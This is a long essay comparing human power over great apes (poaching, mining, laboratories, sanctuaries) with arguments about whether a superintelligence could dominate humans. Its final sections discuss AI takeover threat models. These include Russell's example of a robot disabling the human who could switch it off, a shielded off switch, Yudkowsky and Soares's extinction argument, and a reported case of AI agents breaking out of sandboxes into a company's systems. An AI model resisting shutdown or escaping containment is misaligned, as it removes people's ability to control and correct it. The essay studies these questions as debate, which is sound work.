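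Robbins and colleagues recommend leaving some groups unhabituated, to limit the spread of human diseases and reduce the need for vets. Those gorillas would have less contact with people and more control over where they go. But judging by the study's figures, their population would slowly decline unless conventional protection improved.

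## Apes neglected, hunted and held captive

Grauer's gorilla, also called the eastern lowland gorilla, is the mountain gorilla's closest relative and the world's largest primate. It lives only in the eastern DRC. While mountain gorillas were increasing, Grauer's gorillas declined by roughly 60 per cent in about 20 years, to fewer than 7,000, according to the assessment Senckenberg announced in August 2026.

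Experts made the assessment without a new count. They reconstructed the historical range of both kinds of eastern gorilla and divided it into five areas, four of them for Grauer's. For each area they judged how the gorillas were doing, what threatened them and how much conservation had helped. Grauer's gorilla scored 15 per cent for recovery and even the mountain gorilla scored only 25 per cent, where 100 per cent would mean thriving across its whole former range.

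### Counting nests

The population figures seem to come from earlier surveys. In the mid-1990s, biologists estimated the number of Grauer's gorillas at 16,900. *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate* (Plumptre, Nixon and colleagues, 2016) put it at 3,800, with a margin of error from 1,280 to 9,050. *Changes in Grauer's gorilla (Gorilla beringei graueri) and other primate populations* (Plumptre, Kirkby and colleagues, 2021) reported a more thorough survey of the gorillas' heartland, which found more than 4,400 there alone, and so raised the estimated world total to 6,800.

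That is 60 per cent below 16,900, so the decline Senckenberg reports probably began in the 1990s, somewhat more than 20 years ago. The L.A. Times' *Reintroduced Grauer's gorilla is raising baby in Central African national park* (2026) still repeats the old figure, and a reader who compared it with Senckenberg's might think the number of gorillas had nearly doubled.

Surveyors seldom see gorillas in dense forest, so they count the nests gorillas sleep in. Between 2011 and 2019, teams walked 230 straight lines through Kahuzi-Biega National Park and the neighbouring Oku forest, usually with a local hunter as their guide. They measured how far each nest was from the line, which let them estimate how many nests they had missed. They then converted nests into gorillas:

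gorillas per km² = nests per km² ÷ (nests each gorilla builds per day × days a nest lasts)

The researchers assumed that a gorilla builds one nest a day and that a nest lasts 106 days, so they counted every 106 nests as one gorilla. The 106-day figure came from other parts of the Congo basin. Nests that the team monitored in the park's highlands lasted only 61 days on average. If nests decayed that fast everywhere, there would be about 1.7 times as many gorillas as the survey suggests. But the researchers also used 106 days for the 1990s survey, so correcting the figure would raise both totals and leave the percentage decline about the same.

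### Hunting, war or lost forest

Deutschlandfunk (2026) reported that Senckenberg blamed poaching, habitat loss and armed conflict, but neither says how much each contributed. The effects of poaching and war may be impossible to separate, because the war seems to have killed gorillas mostly by increasing poaching. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, hundreds of thousands of refugees fled to the DRC, where a civil war began in 1996. Militias and soldiers took control of small mines deep in the forest, and the men there shot animals for food. Rangers often could not stop them. More than 150 rangers were killed in the insecurity in the eastern DRC in the 20 years to 2016.

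Lost forest probably mattered less. In the main part of the gorillas' range, the area where they lived shrank by 29.5 per cent between 1994 and the 2016 study. Over about the same period, their numbers in the lowlands of Kahuzi-Biega fell by 87 per cent. Even if people had cleared all of the abandoned area, that would not explain most of the decline.

Chimpanzees provide better evidence. They live in the same forests, but their numbers in the park hardly changed, which would be surprising if the main problem were a lack of forest. Hunting can explain the difference. Plumptre and colleagues point out that a gorilla yields a lot of meat for one cartridge, and that gorillas move in groups that hunters can easily track. Chimpanzees often slip away silently when hunters approach, whereas a silverback, the adult male who leads a gorilla group, turns to threaten them and may get shot.

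The researchers say only that hunting is "likely responsible". Nobody counted the gorillas that hunters killed, and old gorilla and chimpanzee nests look alike, so misidentified nests may have made one species seem to do worse and the other better. Still, gorillas were more common farther from mines, roads and villages, and most monkeys had also declined.

The hunters killed gorillas for meat, and a large antelope would have fed them too. A miner who will leave when the gold runs out has no reason to spare any gorillas, and once they are gone he can keep hunting monkeys.

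Another source of food for the miners might have saved many gorillas, and so might guards. Half the gorillas in the park's highlands disappeared in the 1990s, when insecurity disrupted the patrols, but their numbers recovered after 2000 with better protection and the return of tourists. Plumptre and colleagues recommended stopping mining in protected areas, disarming the rebels who controlled the mines and paying Congolese soldiers better, so that they would be more willing to help protect wildlife.

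In Oku, gorilla numbers have stayed about the same since the 1990s, which Senckenberg presents as evidence that conservation works. Local people can look after the forest there because the rebels tolerate them. But outside conservationists gave the community little support before 2011, so the area's remoteness may explain much of the stability in the earlier years.

### The trade in infants

In 2016 an 18-month-old Grauer's gorilla called Lulingu arrived at a sanctuary in the eastern DRC. The Congolese wildlife authority and a veterinary charity had rescued her from traffickers, the L.A. Times reports.

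Traffickers want infant apes alive to sell as pets or for display. Poachers usually shoot the mother because she will fight to keep her infant, and they sometimes shoot other members of the group. They may then eat or sell the mother's body.

Nobody knows how many apes die in this way. *Stolen Apes*, a 2013 report by the United Nations Environment Programme, estimated that the illegal trade had removed at least 22,218 great apes from the wild between 2005 and 2011, almost two-thirds of them chimpanzees. Its investigators had records of only 1,808 captured apes. The rest is an estimate of the apes that nobody found and those that died during hunts or on the way to market. A different guess about how many chimpanzees die for each infant captured would change the total a great deal. The number killed purely for meat is even less certain, because the hunting is illegal and eating the meat destroys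 the evidence.

Buyers could prevent these deaths by not buying infant apes, and police could make buying them riskier. Confiscating an infant helps that infant but comes too late to save its mother.

### Forest cleared for something else

There may have been a million chimpanzees at the start of the twentieth century. *Human-Borne Pathogens*, a review of diseases that people pass to apes, gives a range of 172,000 to 300,000 for the number remaining in the wild, and reports that chimpanzees have disappeared from four of the 25 countries where they used to live. The figure of a million can only be a rough guess, but the decline was clearly large.

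Farmers cleared much of the forest, most of them to grow food for their families. *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region* lists subsistence farming, poaching and industrial mining as the main threats to western chimpanzees. Their population fell by 80 per cent between 1990 and 2014, while their range shrank by only 20 per cent. As with Grauer's gorilla, many of the chimpanzees disappeared from areas where the species still lives.

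Loggers don't always destroy a forest, and some primates can survive for a while in what is left. According to *Primates in peril*, a review covering the DRC, Indonesia and two other countries, logging thins the canopy and dries out the forest below. More trees then die, fires become more common, and the large trees that provide food and resting places do not grow back easily. Loggers also build roads that hunters and settlers can use, so a logging company with no interest in apes can make it much easier for other people to kill them.

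The same mixture appears in Asia, where every species of orangutan is critically endangered. The ecologist Maria Voigt and colleagues estimated in 2018 that Borneo had lost about 148,500 orangutans between 1999 and 2015. Orangutans disappeared fastest where people had cut down the forest or replaced it with plantations, but more orangutans in total disappeared from areas that were still forest, which suggests that people were killing them there. Some hunters killed them for meat, and some farmers killed them for raiding crops. The farmers' killing is closer to the campaign against wolves than to hunting for food.

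### How far the harm from a mine reaches

*Threat of mining to African great apes* (Junker, Quoss and colleagues, *Science Advances*, 2024) combined the locations of operating and planned industrial mines in 17 African countries with maps of ape density. It counted the apes within 10 kilometres of a mine, where clearing, noise and light might affect them directly, and those within 50 kilometres, where new roads and people looking for work might bring hunting, farming and disease. Nearly 180,000 apes are at risk, according to *New research shows more than one-third of Africa's great apes face risks*, a press release from Re:wild, the conservation organisation where Junker works.

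The headline number is a count of apes living near mines, and most of these apes may be in good health. It also depends heavily on the distance chosen. The country figures in Junker's supplementary tables add up to about 16,500 apes within 10 kilometres of a mine and 206,000 within 50 kilometres, which is somewhat more than the headline number. In Guinea, the share of apes at risk is 7 per cent using 10 kilometres and 83 per cent using 50.

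The supplementary tables also show why it is hard to blame mines for a local shortage of apes. In the Republic of the Congo, ape density within 10 kilometres of operating mines was about half that elsewhere, but it was just as low around mines that hadn't opened yet. Companies may happen to look for minerals where few apes live, or exploration may already have driven apes away, since it can involve clearing vegetation, drilling and blasting.

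The study could also understate the danger. It excluded small-scale and illegal mines, as Inside Climate News' *The Global Mining Boom Puts African Great Apes at Greater Risk* notes, and these would include most of the mines where militias shot gorillas. The country figures leave out the DRC, which has more dense-forest mines than any other country south of the Sahara and is the only country with wild bonobos.

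Newer research gives a better idea of how far forest loss spreads. Morton, Bousfield and colleagues (2026), in *Mining triggers extensive additional deforestation in sub-Saharan Africa*, studied 16,627 clusters of mines that appeared between 2001 and 2020. They compared the increase in deforestation around a mine after it opened with the change over the same years around sites where mining hadn't started. This comparison cancels out any trend that affected both places equally, such as a rise in food prices.

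After ten years, a mine had increased the share of forest lost by 8 percentage points within one kilometre and by 1.1 points between 10 and 20 kilometres away. For every hectare the mine cleared, other people cleared about 34 more nearby within five years, mostly for farms. In the DRC, they cleared 58.

Given these results, 50 kilometres seems a generous limit for forest loss in Africa, though other researchers have found extra clearing 70 kilometres from large mines in the Brazilian Amazon. Morton and colleagues measured forest loss but not ape numbers, and hunters can do a lot of harm without felling trees. If hunters follow the roads well beyond the new farms, a map of deforestation will miss much of the harm to apes.

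### Deaths that someone foresaw

A farmer who clears two hectares outside a mining town may never have seen a chimpanzee. If one later starves because its fruit trees are gone, the farmer hasn't really chosen that outcome. The mining company's position is different when its own consultants have told it that chimpanzees live on the site.

Some companies plan for the loss with an "offset", which means paying to protect or restore apes elsewhere to make up for those the mine will harm. These companies have foreseen the harm and decided to dig anyway. They may sincerely want the offset to work, but Genevieve Campbell, a researcher at Re:wild, says there is no example of a successful offset for great apes. Companies usually fund offsets only while the mine operates, which is about 20 years, but most of the damage to apes is permanent.

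Many companies also avoid finding out much in advance about the harm they may cause. Inside Climate News reports that most count only the direct damage inside their concessions, and only once extraction has begun. About 1 per cent of the data in the IUCN's great ape database comes from mining areas. By the time a company surveys the apes, years of exploration may already have changed the population. Because it waited so long to look, the company can truthfully say it had no evidence of serious harm.

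Snares set for antelope raise the same question on a smaller scale. A man who has hunted in gorilla forest for years knows that snares sometimes catch gorillas, and he sets them anyway.

None of these people need apes to get their copper, maize or antelope. The best chance to prevent harm from a mine is before exploration, when the company could still choose another site. The company would need a survey by then and a reason to act on it, such as a bank that refuses to lend. The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that lends to businesses, already sets strict conditions for mining in habitats it considers critical, but earlier maps of those habitats left out large areas where apes live. Preventing the damage from farming is harder because thousands of families would need another way to feed themselves.

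### Chimpanzees in laboratories

In the late 1950s, trappers in Cameroon caught a young chimpanzee who ended up with the United States Air Force. Trainers in New Mexico taught him to push levers when lights came on, giving him banana pellets for correct responses and electric shocks to his feet for mistakes. In January 1961 he flew into space for a few minutes and pushed his levers there, which helped persuade engineers that an astronaut could work in orbit. The newspapers called him Ham. He later spent 17 years at the National Zoo in Washington.

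Medical researchers, like the Air Force, wanted chimpanzees because they are similar to humans. Chimpanzees can catch hepatitis B and C, so scientists infected them to study the viruses and used them to test the first hepatitis B vaccine. In 1986 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, started breeding chimpanzees for work on AIDS. But chimpanzees infected with HIV seldom became ill, so they were much less useful than researchers had hoped. The NIH stopped breeding them in 1995, by which time American laboratories had more chimpanzees than they wanted.

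This was exploitation, and it required nearly total control, because a scientist testing a vaccine has to decide what the animal eats, which animals it meets and which viruses enter its blood. Unlike the men in the mining camps, the researchers needed their apes alive, so they provided food and veterinary care. Once they had too many apes, this care became a long-term expense with little return, because a chimpanzee may live for 50 years, far longer than an experiment lasts.

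In 2000 Congress passed a law to create a sanctuary system for chimpanzees that the government no longer needed for research. The law largely ruled out killing them to save money. Research on chimpanzees continued, and in 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, concluded that most of it was unnecessary. Its committee asked whether scientists could get the same knowledge in another way, and whether giving up research on chimpanzees would seriously slow progress against dangerous diseases. The members couldn't agree on whether chimpanzees were needed to develop a vaccine to prevent hepatitis C.

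The NIH decided in 2013 to retire most of its chimpanzees but keep up to 50 in case researchers needed them. In November 2015 it announced that it would retire those too. By then it had received only one application to use them, which the applicants withdrew. Earlier that year the Fish and Wildlife Service had classified captive chimpanzees as endangered, so harmful experiments on them required a permit.

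Concern for the animals clearly played a part. Campaigners had pressed for the change for years, and the NIH's director, Francis Collins, said that chimpanzees deserved special respect as humans' closest relatives. But the NIH made the final decision when it had almost nothing to lose. It is hard to know what the agency would have done if an urgently needed vaccine could only have been developed using chimpanzees. Earlier experiments were avoidable where another method could have answered the same question. Otherwise, sparing the chimpanzees would have meant going without the results or waiting longer for them.

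Most of the government's retired chimpanzees have gone to Chimp Haven, a large sanctuary in Louisiana. But in 2019 the NIH decided to leave 44 others at a former research facility in Alamogordo, New Mexico, because it considered them too frail to travel. The law of 2000 gave animal protection groups a way to challenge the agency that controlled the chimpanzees. They sued, and in 2022 a federal judge ruled that the NIH had broken the law.

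### Captivity with care

The chimpanzees at Chimp Haven still live behind barriers. People decide how much space they have, which other chimpanzees they live with and what they eat. But the chimpanzees no longer undergo experiments, and the staff want nothing from them that would require hurting them. Sending them to Africa wouldn't set them free in any useful sense, since most have never had to find food or avoid a hunter.

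A good zoo offers similar care. Its keepers may be devoted to the gorillas, but the zoo also needs gorillas to attract visitors, and it may breed more when the old ones die. Breeding programmes decide which animals should mate, move some to other zoos and put others on contraceptives. Whether a particular gorilla is worse off for living this way depends on its enclosure, its companions and the life it is compared with. A zoo gorilla is safe from poachers, but it can't choose where to go each day, and heart disease is a leading cause of death among captive gorillas.

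Better care can cost a zoo money that it doesn't recover through ticket sales. A sanctuary has less of this conflict, though it still has to please its donors. If apes stopped arriving, a sanctuary for victims of the ape trade would have achieved part of its purpose, whereas a zoo would have lost an attraction.

Lulingu's sanctuary, a 40-acre site where gorillas act as adoptive mothers, tries to make its control over the animals temporary. Its staff raised Lulingu among other gorillas in surroundings much like her natural habitat, then released her in a remote part of Virunga National Park. In October 2026 the L.A. Times reported that she had given birth and that she and her infant were doing well. Her case shows that a gorilla captured as an infant need not spend its life in captivity, though one case can't show how released gorillas usually fare.

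The staff are now considering whether to release more gorillas. Each released gorilla could choose where it goes but would lose most of the people who watch over it. Since early 2025, a rebel group called the March 23 Movement has taken over large parts of the park, and poaching and trafficking have increased.

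## Which relation the great-ape case shows

Lulingu has lived under several kinds of human power. Traffickers kept her alive to sell her, sanctuary staff raised her so that she could leave them, and she now lives in a park where a rebel army has taken over large areas. People wanted different things from her at each stage, but they could always have decided whether she survived, and she had no such power over them.

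Asking the same four questions about each case makes the cases easier to compare: whether humans could decide the outcome, what humans wanted, whether the apes depended on human goodwill, and whether anything limited human power.

| Apes | Could humans decide? | What did they want? | Did the apes depend on goodwill? | Was human power checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain gorillas with guards | Yes | The gorillas' survival, and income from tourists | Partly, since tourism also protected them | Partly, by park laws and armed rangers |
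| Grauer's gorillas near militia mines | Yes | Meat | They had little goodwill to lose | Hardly at all |
| Chimpanzees near farms and industrial mines | Yes | Crops and minerals | Only a little, since few people were protecting them | Slightly, by wildlife laws and some lenders' conditions |
| Infants in the illegal trade | Yes | A live animal to sell | Not until someone rescued them | Weakly, by laws against the trade |
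| Chimpanzees in laboratories | Yes | Medical knowledge | Increasingly, once researchers had too many | Hardly at first, later by Congress and the courts |
| Chimpanzees in sanctuaries | Yes | The chimpanzees' welfare | Heavily | Partly, by law |

In every case, humans had power over the apes, in the sense that the apes' fate depended largely on what people did and the apes couldn't make them act differently. This doesn't mean that any particular person could decide what happened. Rangers often couldn't get militias out of the mines, and nobody stopped Ebola from killing tens of thousands of western lowland gorillas.

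The other answers vary so much that we can predict very little about what people will do to a particular ape from human power alone. They may give it medical care, photograph it, infect it or eat it.

Apes also tend to depend most on goodwill where people treat them best. A retired chimpanzee in Louisiana would lose a lot if people stopped caring about it, while a gorilla near a militia's mine had very little to lose in this way, though it would have gained a great deal if the miners had started to care.

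The miners' hunting was predation, which means killing or capturing members of a weaker party to use them. The laboratories combined control with exploitation, and the people who cleared forests mostly neglected the apes living there. Only farmers' killing of orangutans on Borneo came close to elimination.

### Humanity is not one agent

People want different things from the gorillas in the Virungas, so it makes little sense to ask what humanity wants from them. On a single day, a poacher may set a snare, a guard may cut it, and a donor in Berlin may pay part of the guard's wages.

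This matters for republicans, who think of domination as a relation between particular agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit and Christian List, like Lovett, think that a group can dominate only if its members can act together. The human species can't meet this condition, though a militia or a government can. Smaller groups may come close without formal organisation. If a gorilla raids a banana field, the farmer can probably count on the neighbours to help drive it out.

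Blake accepts that it is usually misleading to speak of a homogeneous "humanity" that wields power, since an American billionaire and a Congolese farmworker have so little in common. But he thinks they share a basic power over other forms of life, because either can swat a mosquito without any immediate consequence. This argument is weaker for gorillas, because an unarmed farmworker couldn't overpower a silverback. His power over gorillas depends on wire snares and guns, and on nobody stopping him from using them.

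Wild apes therefore depend on some humans restraining others. In the Virungas, for example, guards can keep gorillas safe from poachers even if the poachers become no kinder. A kind master's slave, by contrast, is protected by the kindness of the same person who could hurt him.

### Protection from a danger that people made

One might object that guarding gorillas isn't really goodwill, because people set the snares that the guards remove, and rescuing someone from a danger you created isn't much of a favour.

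But a person can have goodwill towards someone regardless of who caused the danger. The arsonist might sincerely care about the family by the time he goes back in to rescue them. The guard has a stronger claim to goodwill because he didn't set the snare. Who caused the danger does affect how much thanks the rescuer deserves. If people caused the harm, they may be obliged to help, but the gorillas still depend on somebody being willing to do it.

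How apes would fare if humans disappeared depends on which humans and which apes. If every human disappeared, mountain gorillas would probably do better after a few years, as the snares decayed and the forest spread over the farms. If only the guards, vets and donors disappeared, the gorillas would probably decline. They need people in general not to harm them, and they need support from particular people because others do harm them. The chimpanzees at Chimp Haven would be in trouble in either case.

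Support can also create a need for more support. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka treat wild animals as members of sovereign communities. They approve of intervention that restores a community's independence but not of intervention that makes it dependent. By this standard, cutting a snare off a gorilla's wrist is acceptable. Getting gorillas used to people is harder to justify, because gorillas that have lost their fear of people are in more danger if the guards leave.

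Powerful agents sometimes support weaker ones for reasons other than goodwill. Swedish hunters put out food for wild boars and defend this partly as a way to prevent starvation in winter. The food also draws the boars to places where hunters can shoot them. Hunters who feed boars kill three times as many as those who don't, according to von Essen and Allen's *The Republican Zoopolis*. A hunter may sincerely want to keep the boars from starving, but he'd have a reason to feed them even if he didn't.

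### Can an ape be dominated?

Lovett limits domination to agents, meaning beings with a general ability to act intentionally on their beliefs and desires. This probably excludes the Xerces blue butterfly, but apes seem to qualify. The chimpanzee Ham pushed levers to get banana pellets and avoid shocks, and chimpanzees that slip away from hunters presumably want to avoid them.

Erica von Essen, an environmental researcher in Sweden, and the philosopher Michael Allen begin with an example like that of the kindly slaveholder. A guard at a wildlife park leaves the animals alone, but they are still subject to his arbitrary will because he could interfere whenever he liked and nothing obliges him to help when they need it.

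But von Essen and Allen distinguish the animals from a slave, who knows that his master could interfere at any time and so stays cowed and can't plan his life. A boar can't anticipate interference and, as far as anyone knows, has no life plan to spoil. They therefore propose a weaker kind of domination, defined as arbitrary interference with the good of a creature that people have dealings with. People can identify this good by watching what the animal characteristically does. For a boar it includes rooting, wallowing and living in family groups led by females.

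Republicans may not need to make this concession. Pettit thinks Torvald dominates Nora even if she feels relaxed about him. If domination doesn't require Nora to be afraid, it is hard to see why it would require an ape to be. The weaker definition also has a problem, because it requires interference. Under it, the guard who leaves his animals alone doesn't dominate them, although his example was supposed to show that unused power is enough for domination.

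A better reason for hesitation is that republicans value being able to make one's own choices without anyone's permission. Apes choose where to feed and whom to follow. A fence or a snare removes those choices, but a change in a park's legal status removes none until someone acts on it. A human who learned of the change could start worrying and making other plans, while a gorilla would behave as before. Unused power therefore seems to matter less to apes' present freedom than to humans', though it matters just as much to their safety.

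Being able to leave also matters. *Interspecies Freedom* (Canavan, 2026) describes a cat called Gustav who gets food, affection and a warm bed from his household, but could decide any day not to come back. He sometimes stays with other people in the neighbourhood. A gorilla in the Virungas can walk away from its guards, but it risks being caught in a snare. The guards aren't holding it captive, but the dangers around it make their protection hard to give up.

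Martha Nussbaum claims that no animal escapes human domination, which is sweeping even if apes can be dominated. She argues that people everywhere obstruct animals trying to live in their characteristic ways, sometimes without meaning to, and she treats this mainly as an injustice. Sharon Krause, a political theorist whom Blake discusses alongside Nussbaum, is closer to the republicans and defines domination as being subject to "insufficiently checked power and exploitation". By that definition, Nussbaum's claim is true of gorillas only if the laws protecting them don't check human power enough.

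### Laws that apes can't use

Pettit requires that people subject to a power be able to challenge how it treats them. Gorillas can't, so by his standard the laws of a national park don't free them from domination. Allen and von Essen, in *Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination*, contrast this with a view they attribute to Lovett and List, that it is enough for officials to look after the interests of those they govern and for a neutral third party to enforce the rules. A gorilla could benefit from that arrangement without understanding it.

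The political theorist Marcel Wissenburg doubts that giving animals rights would make them free, because animals can't knowingly claim those rights or take part in politics. He compares the result with feudalism, under which lords assign everyone a place and take responsibility for the whole. The animals would still be under human domination, even if it was benevolent.

Allen and von Essen reply that other people can contest the rules on an animal's behalf. They argue that neutral enforcement isn't enough, because a court can enforce a bad rule impartially. They want representatives who can contest the rule itself, as animal welfare organisations in Sweden do when they challenge decisions by the environmental protection agency.

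Speaking for animals has an uncomfortable precedent in apartheid, when white people could have claimed to speak for Black people and might have sincerely believed that they did it well. Allen and von Essen answer that Black South Africans could speak for themselves, so the wrong lay in refusing to let them. Animals can't speak for themselves, and neither can some people with severe cognitive disabilities, for whom most of us accept a representative. In such cases, the representative's claims need to rest on good evidence, and others need to be able to dispute them in public.

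The chimpanzees at Alamogordo had representatives of this kind, whose lawsuit restrained a powerful agency when the apes themselves could do nothing. But both sides could claim to be acting for the chimpanzees, who couldn't choose between them or dismiss a representative who got it wrong.

The law also restrained the agency but not Congress, which could repeal it. Similarly, conservation law can restrain a poacher, but a government that wants to abolish the park faces resistance only from other people, such as judges, donors and its own tourism industry.

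These checks also rely on goodwill in a way that most human rights don't. A woman who sues her employer has her own reasons for doing it, but a gorilla's case needs a lawyer who cares about gorillas, or someone who cares enough to pay for one. People with severe cognitive disabilities also rely partly on others' goodwill, but voters have a self-interested reason to protect them that doesn't apply to gorillas, because voters or their children might one day need the same protection.

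So conservation law is a check on individual people, but at best a weak one on humans as a whole. It still makes apes safer, because protection that depends on laws, charities and several governments collapses only if many people stop caring, whereas an animal in a private cage can lose its protection if one owner loses interest.

### The gorilla argument, stated twice

The ape cases make it possible to separate the two arguments that people draw from the gorilla comparison. The dependence version runs:

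1. Humans can decide what happens to gorillas, and gorillas can neither prevent this nor do the same in return.
2. Humans can do this because of abilities that come from their greater intelligence.
3. A superintelligence would have a similarly decisive advantage over humans in the abilities that matter.
4. Therefore a superintelligence could decide what happened to humans, and humans could neither prevent this nor do the same in return.

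The argument needs only a gap in power. None of its premises depends on what humans want from gorillas or what a machine would want from humans, so it is equally good whether the human is a vet or a poacher. But it doesn't show that humans would depend on the machine's *goodwill* unless we add the premise that nothing else would protect them, such as the machine's self-interest or its fear of a penalty.

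The domination version accepts all of this and continues:

5. Humans have used their power to control, exploit or eliminate other apes.
6. A superintelligence would have a motive to control, exploit or eliminate humans, and would act on it.
7. Therefore a superintelligence would actively dominate humans.

The ape cases only partly support the claim about human conduct. Some people have controlled and exploited some apes, while others have spent their careers protecting them. Even if every human had mistreated every ape, it wouldn't follow that a machine would have a motive to mistreat humans. The miners shot gorillas for food, and scientists infected chimpanzees because humans catch hepatitis. A machine doesn't need food and can't catch hepatitis. It might have other reasons to harm people, but anyone who thinks so has to say what they are, because the ape cases don't show what those reasons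 would be.

### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argues against the domination version. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he describes the reasoning that because humans have domesticated or exterminated less intelligent animals, a super-smart AI would do the same to us. Pinker thinks this confuses intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and it doesn't supply the goal. Humans often want to dominate rivals because natural selection is competitive, but engineers design machines and needn't give them that desire. *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes him as saying that the frightening scenarios project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

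Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a similar case in "Don't Fear the Terminator" (*Scientific American*, 2019). They wrote that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. They cited orangutans, which are among the most intelligent animals but live mostly alone. Female orangutans don't seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over mates. LeCun and Zador suggested that if humans had evolved from something like an orangutan, we might not associate intelligence with dominance.

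This is a good objection to the argument that intelligence brings a wish to rule, but the dependence version doesn't rely on such a wish. A superintelligence with the temperament of a female orangutan could still decide what happened to people. LeCun has also compared future AI systems to a politician's staff, who may be smarter than their boss without wanting the job. That comparison is reassuring partly because the politician keeps power over the staff and can sack them, whereas in the dependence version humans would lose that power over AI.

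The objection also doesn't rule out active domination. American hunters poisoned wolves to protect ranchers' cattle, which didn't require a drive to dominate the wolves.

Russell gave a mathematical version of his coffee example in a public argument with LeCun and Zador, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. This time the robot also has a button that switches off the human who might interrupt it. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is *p*. Then:

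value of leaving the human alone = 1 − *p*

value of pressing the button = 1

The robot does better by pressing the button whenever *p* is above zero, even if it has no wish to dominate anyone.

Zador answered that killing people would be risky for a robot that wasn't omnipotent, because they would retaliate. If retaliation stops the robot with probability *q*, pressing the button is worth only 1 − *q*, and the robot should leave the human alone whenever *q* is greater than *p*. This is a fair correction, but it makes human safety depend on our ability to fight back, which the gorilla argument assumes we would have lost. Zador added that an omnipotent robot would have many other options, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that this was one of the things he wanted to avoid. The people in Zador's example are alive and unconquered, but they can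 no longer stop the robot, as the dependence version predicts.

LeCun mainly answered that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a machine without safeguards, which he compared to building a car without brakes. He said designers could add terms to the objective, change it when problems appeared, and build other machines to police the first. He added that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his own point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people and discovered the mistake afterwards.

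By this stage they were arguing about whether engineers can reliably give a powerful machine the right objectives, and no longer about whether intelligence brings a drive to dominate. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell would not be when human existence was at stake.

LeCun hasn't changed his mind since AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that LeCun said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. If he is right, the agents caused harm without any wish to dominate anyone. That fits his view of intelligence,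 but it also fits Russell's warning about objectives.

A critic can answer the dependence version only by denying the gap in power, and both men also do this. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, and that progress is too gradual for an all-powerful system to appear suddenly. The gorilla argument is about a superintelligence, however slowly it arrives, so it is compatible with both claims.

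Pinker also denies that intelligence is a single quantity that could keep rising until it solved every problem. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some things and bad at others, and has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. He repeated this in September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), addressed to a psychiatrist and blogger who had challenged him to a debate. But he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become, according to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

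Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that abilities tend to rise together. He cites research in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' scores on tests as different as grammar and software engineering. He also mentions a joke paper which argued that no machine could ever be bigger than a human because "bigger" could mean taller, heavier or wider, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person. Russell gives much the same reply to Kevin Kelly.

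Pinker has another argument that doesn't depend on how one measures intelligence. Without human cooperation, he wrote in 2018, even a machine that wanted power would be "an impotent brain in a vat". He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who points out that a machine that designed a better chip would still need somebody to make it, in a factory that uses a lot of energy and materials from all over the world. As long as people run those factories, they can refuse to make the chip, which is a kind of leverage gorillas have never had over us.

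## Which relation advanced AI would create

A machine that needed people to run its chip factories would have a reason to keep at least some of them alive. How it treated them, and what it did once it could run the factories itself, would depend on its goals and how it had come to power. Writers on AI risk disagree about both. Some expect a machine that ignores people, while others think it might be slightly fond of them.

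### Killed as a side effect

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. It wouldn't have to hate anyone. The steps are roughly these:

1. Developers train an AI that mostly does what they want, but its goals differ slightly from theirs.
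2. As the AI becomes more capable, the slight difference becomes a large one.
3. Whatever the AI then wants, it can get more of it with more energy and matter.
4. People live on energy and matter that the AI could use, and it has no reason to leave them any.

Soares defended the second step on the podcast Clearer Thinking by comparing training with human evolution. He defends the last one in a blog post, *But why would the AI kill us?* He argues that the AI could kill everyone without needing their bodies, because Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. He answers the suggestion that it could mine asteroids instead by saying that it could do both.

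The usual objection is that the solar system is enormous, so a superintelligence could easily leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, accepts that this would be cheap. Earth catches only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same share of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, would be:

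0.000000000454 × $170 billion ≈ $77

The billionaire Bernard Arnault could give a stranger $77 without noticing, but he won't do it just because he can afford to. Likewise, an advanced AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors would need some reason to leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth.

If the AI had no reason and people froze, that would be neglect, like the builders' treatment of the Xerces blue. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied at length to Soares's post, thinks pollution from very fast industrial growth is more likely to kill people than the loss of the Sun. Deaths from pollution would resemble the butterfly's case even more closely.

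If an AI had no concern for people, the argument would depend mostly on how many resources it wanted. Yudkowsky openly assumes that at least one superintelligence would want all the sunlight, not just a few gigawatts. His simplest reason is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call that a failure and build another. He also argues that training an AI on harder and harder problems makes it more tenacious, and compares it to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn without having any feelings about chess.

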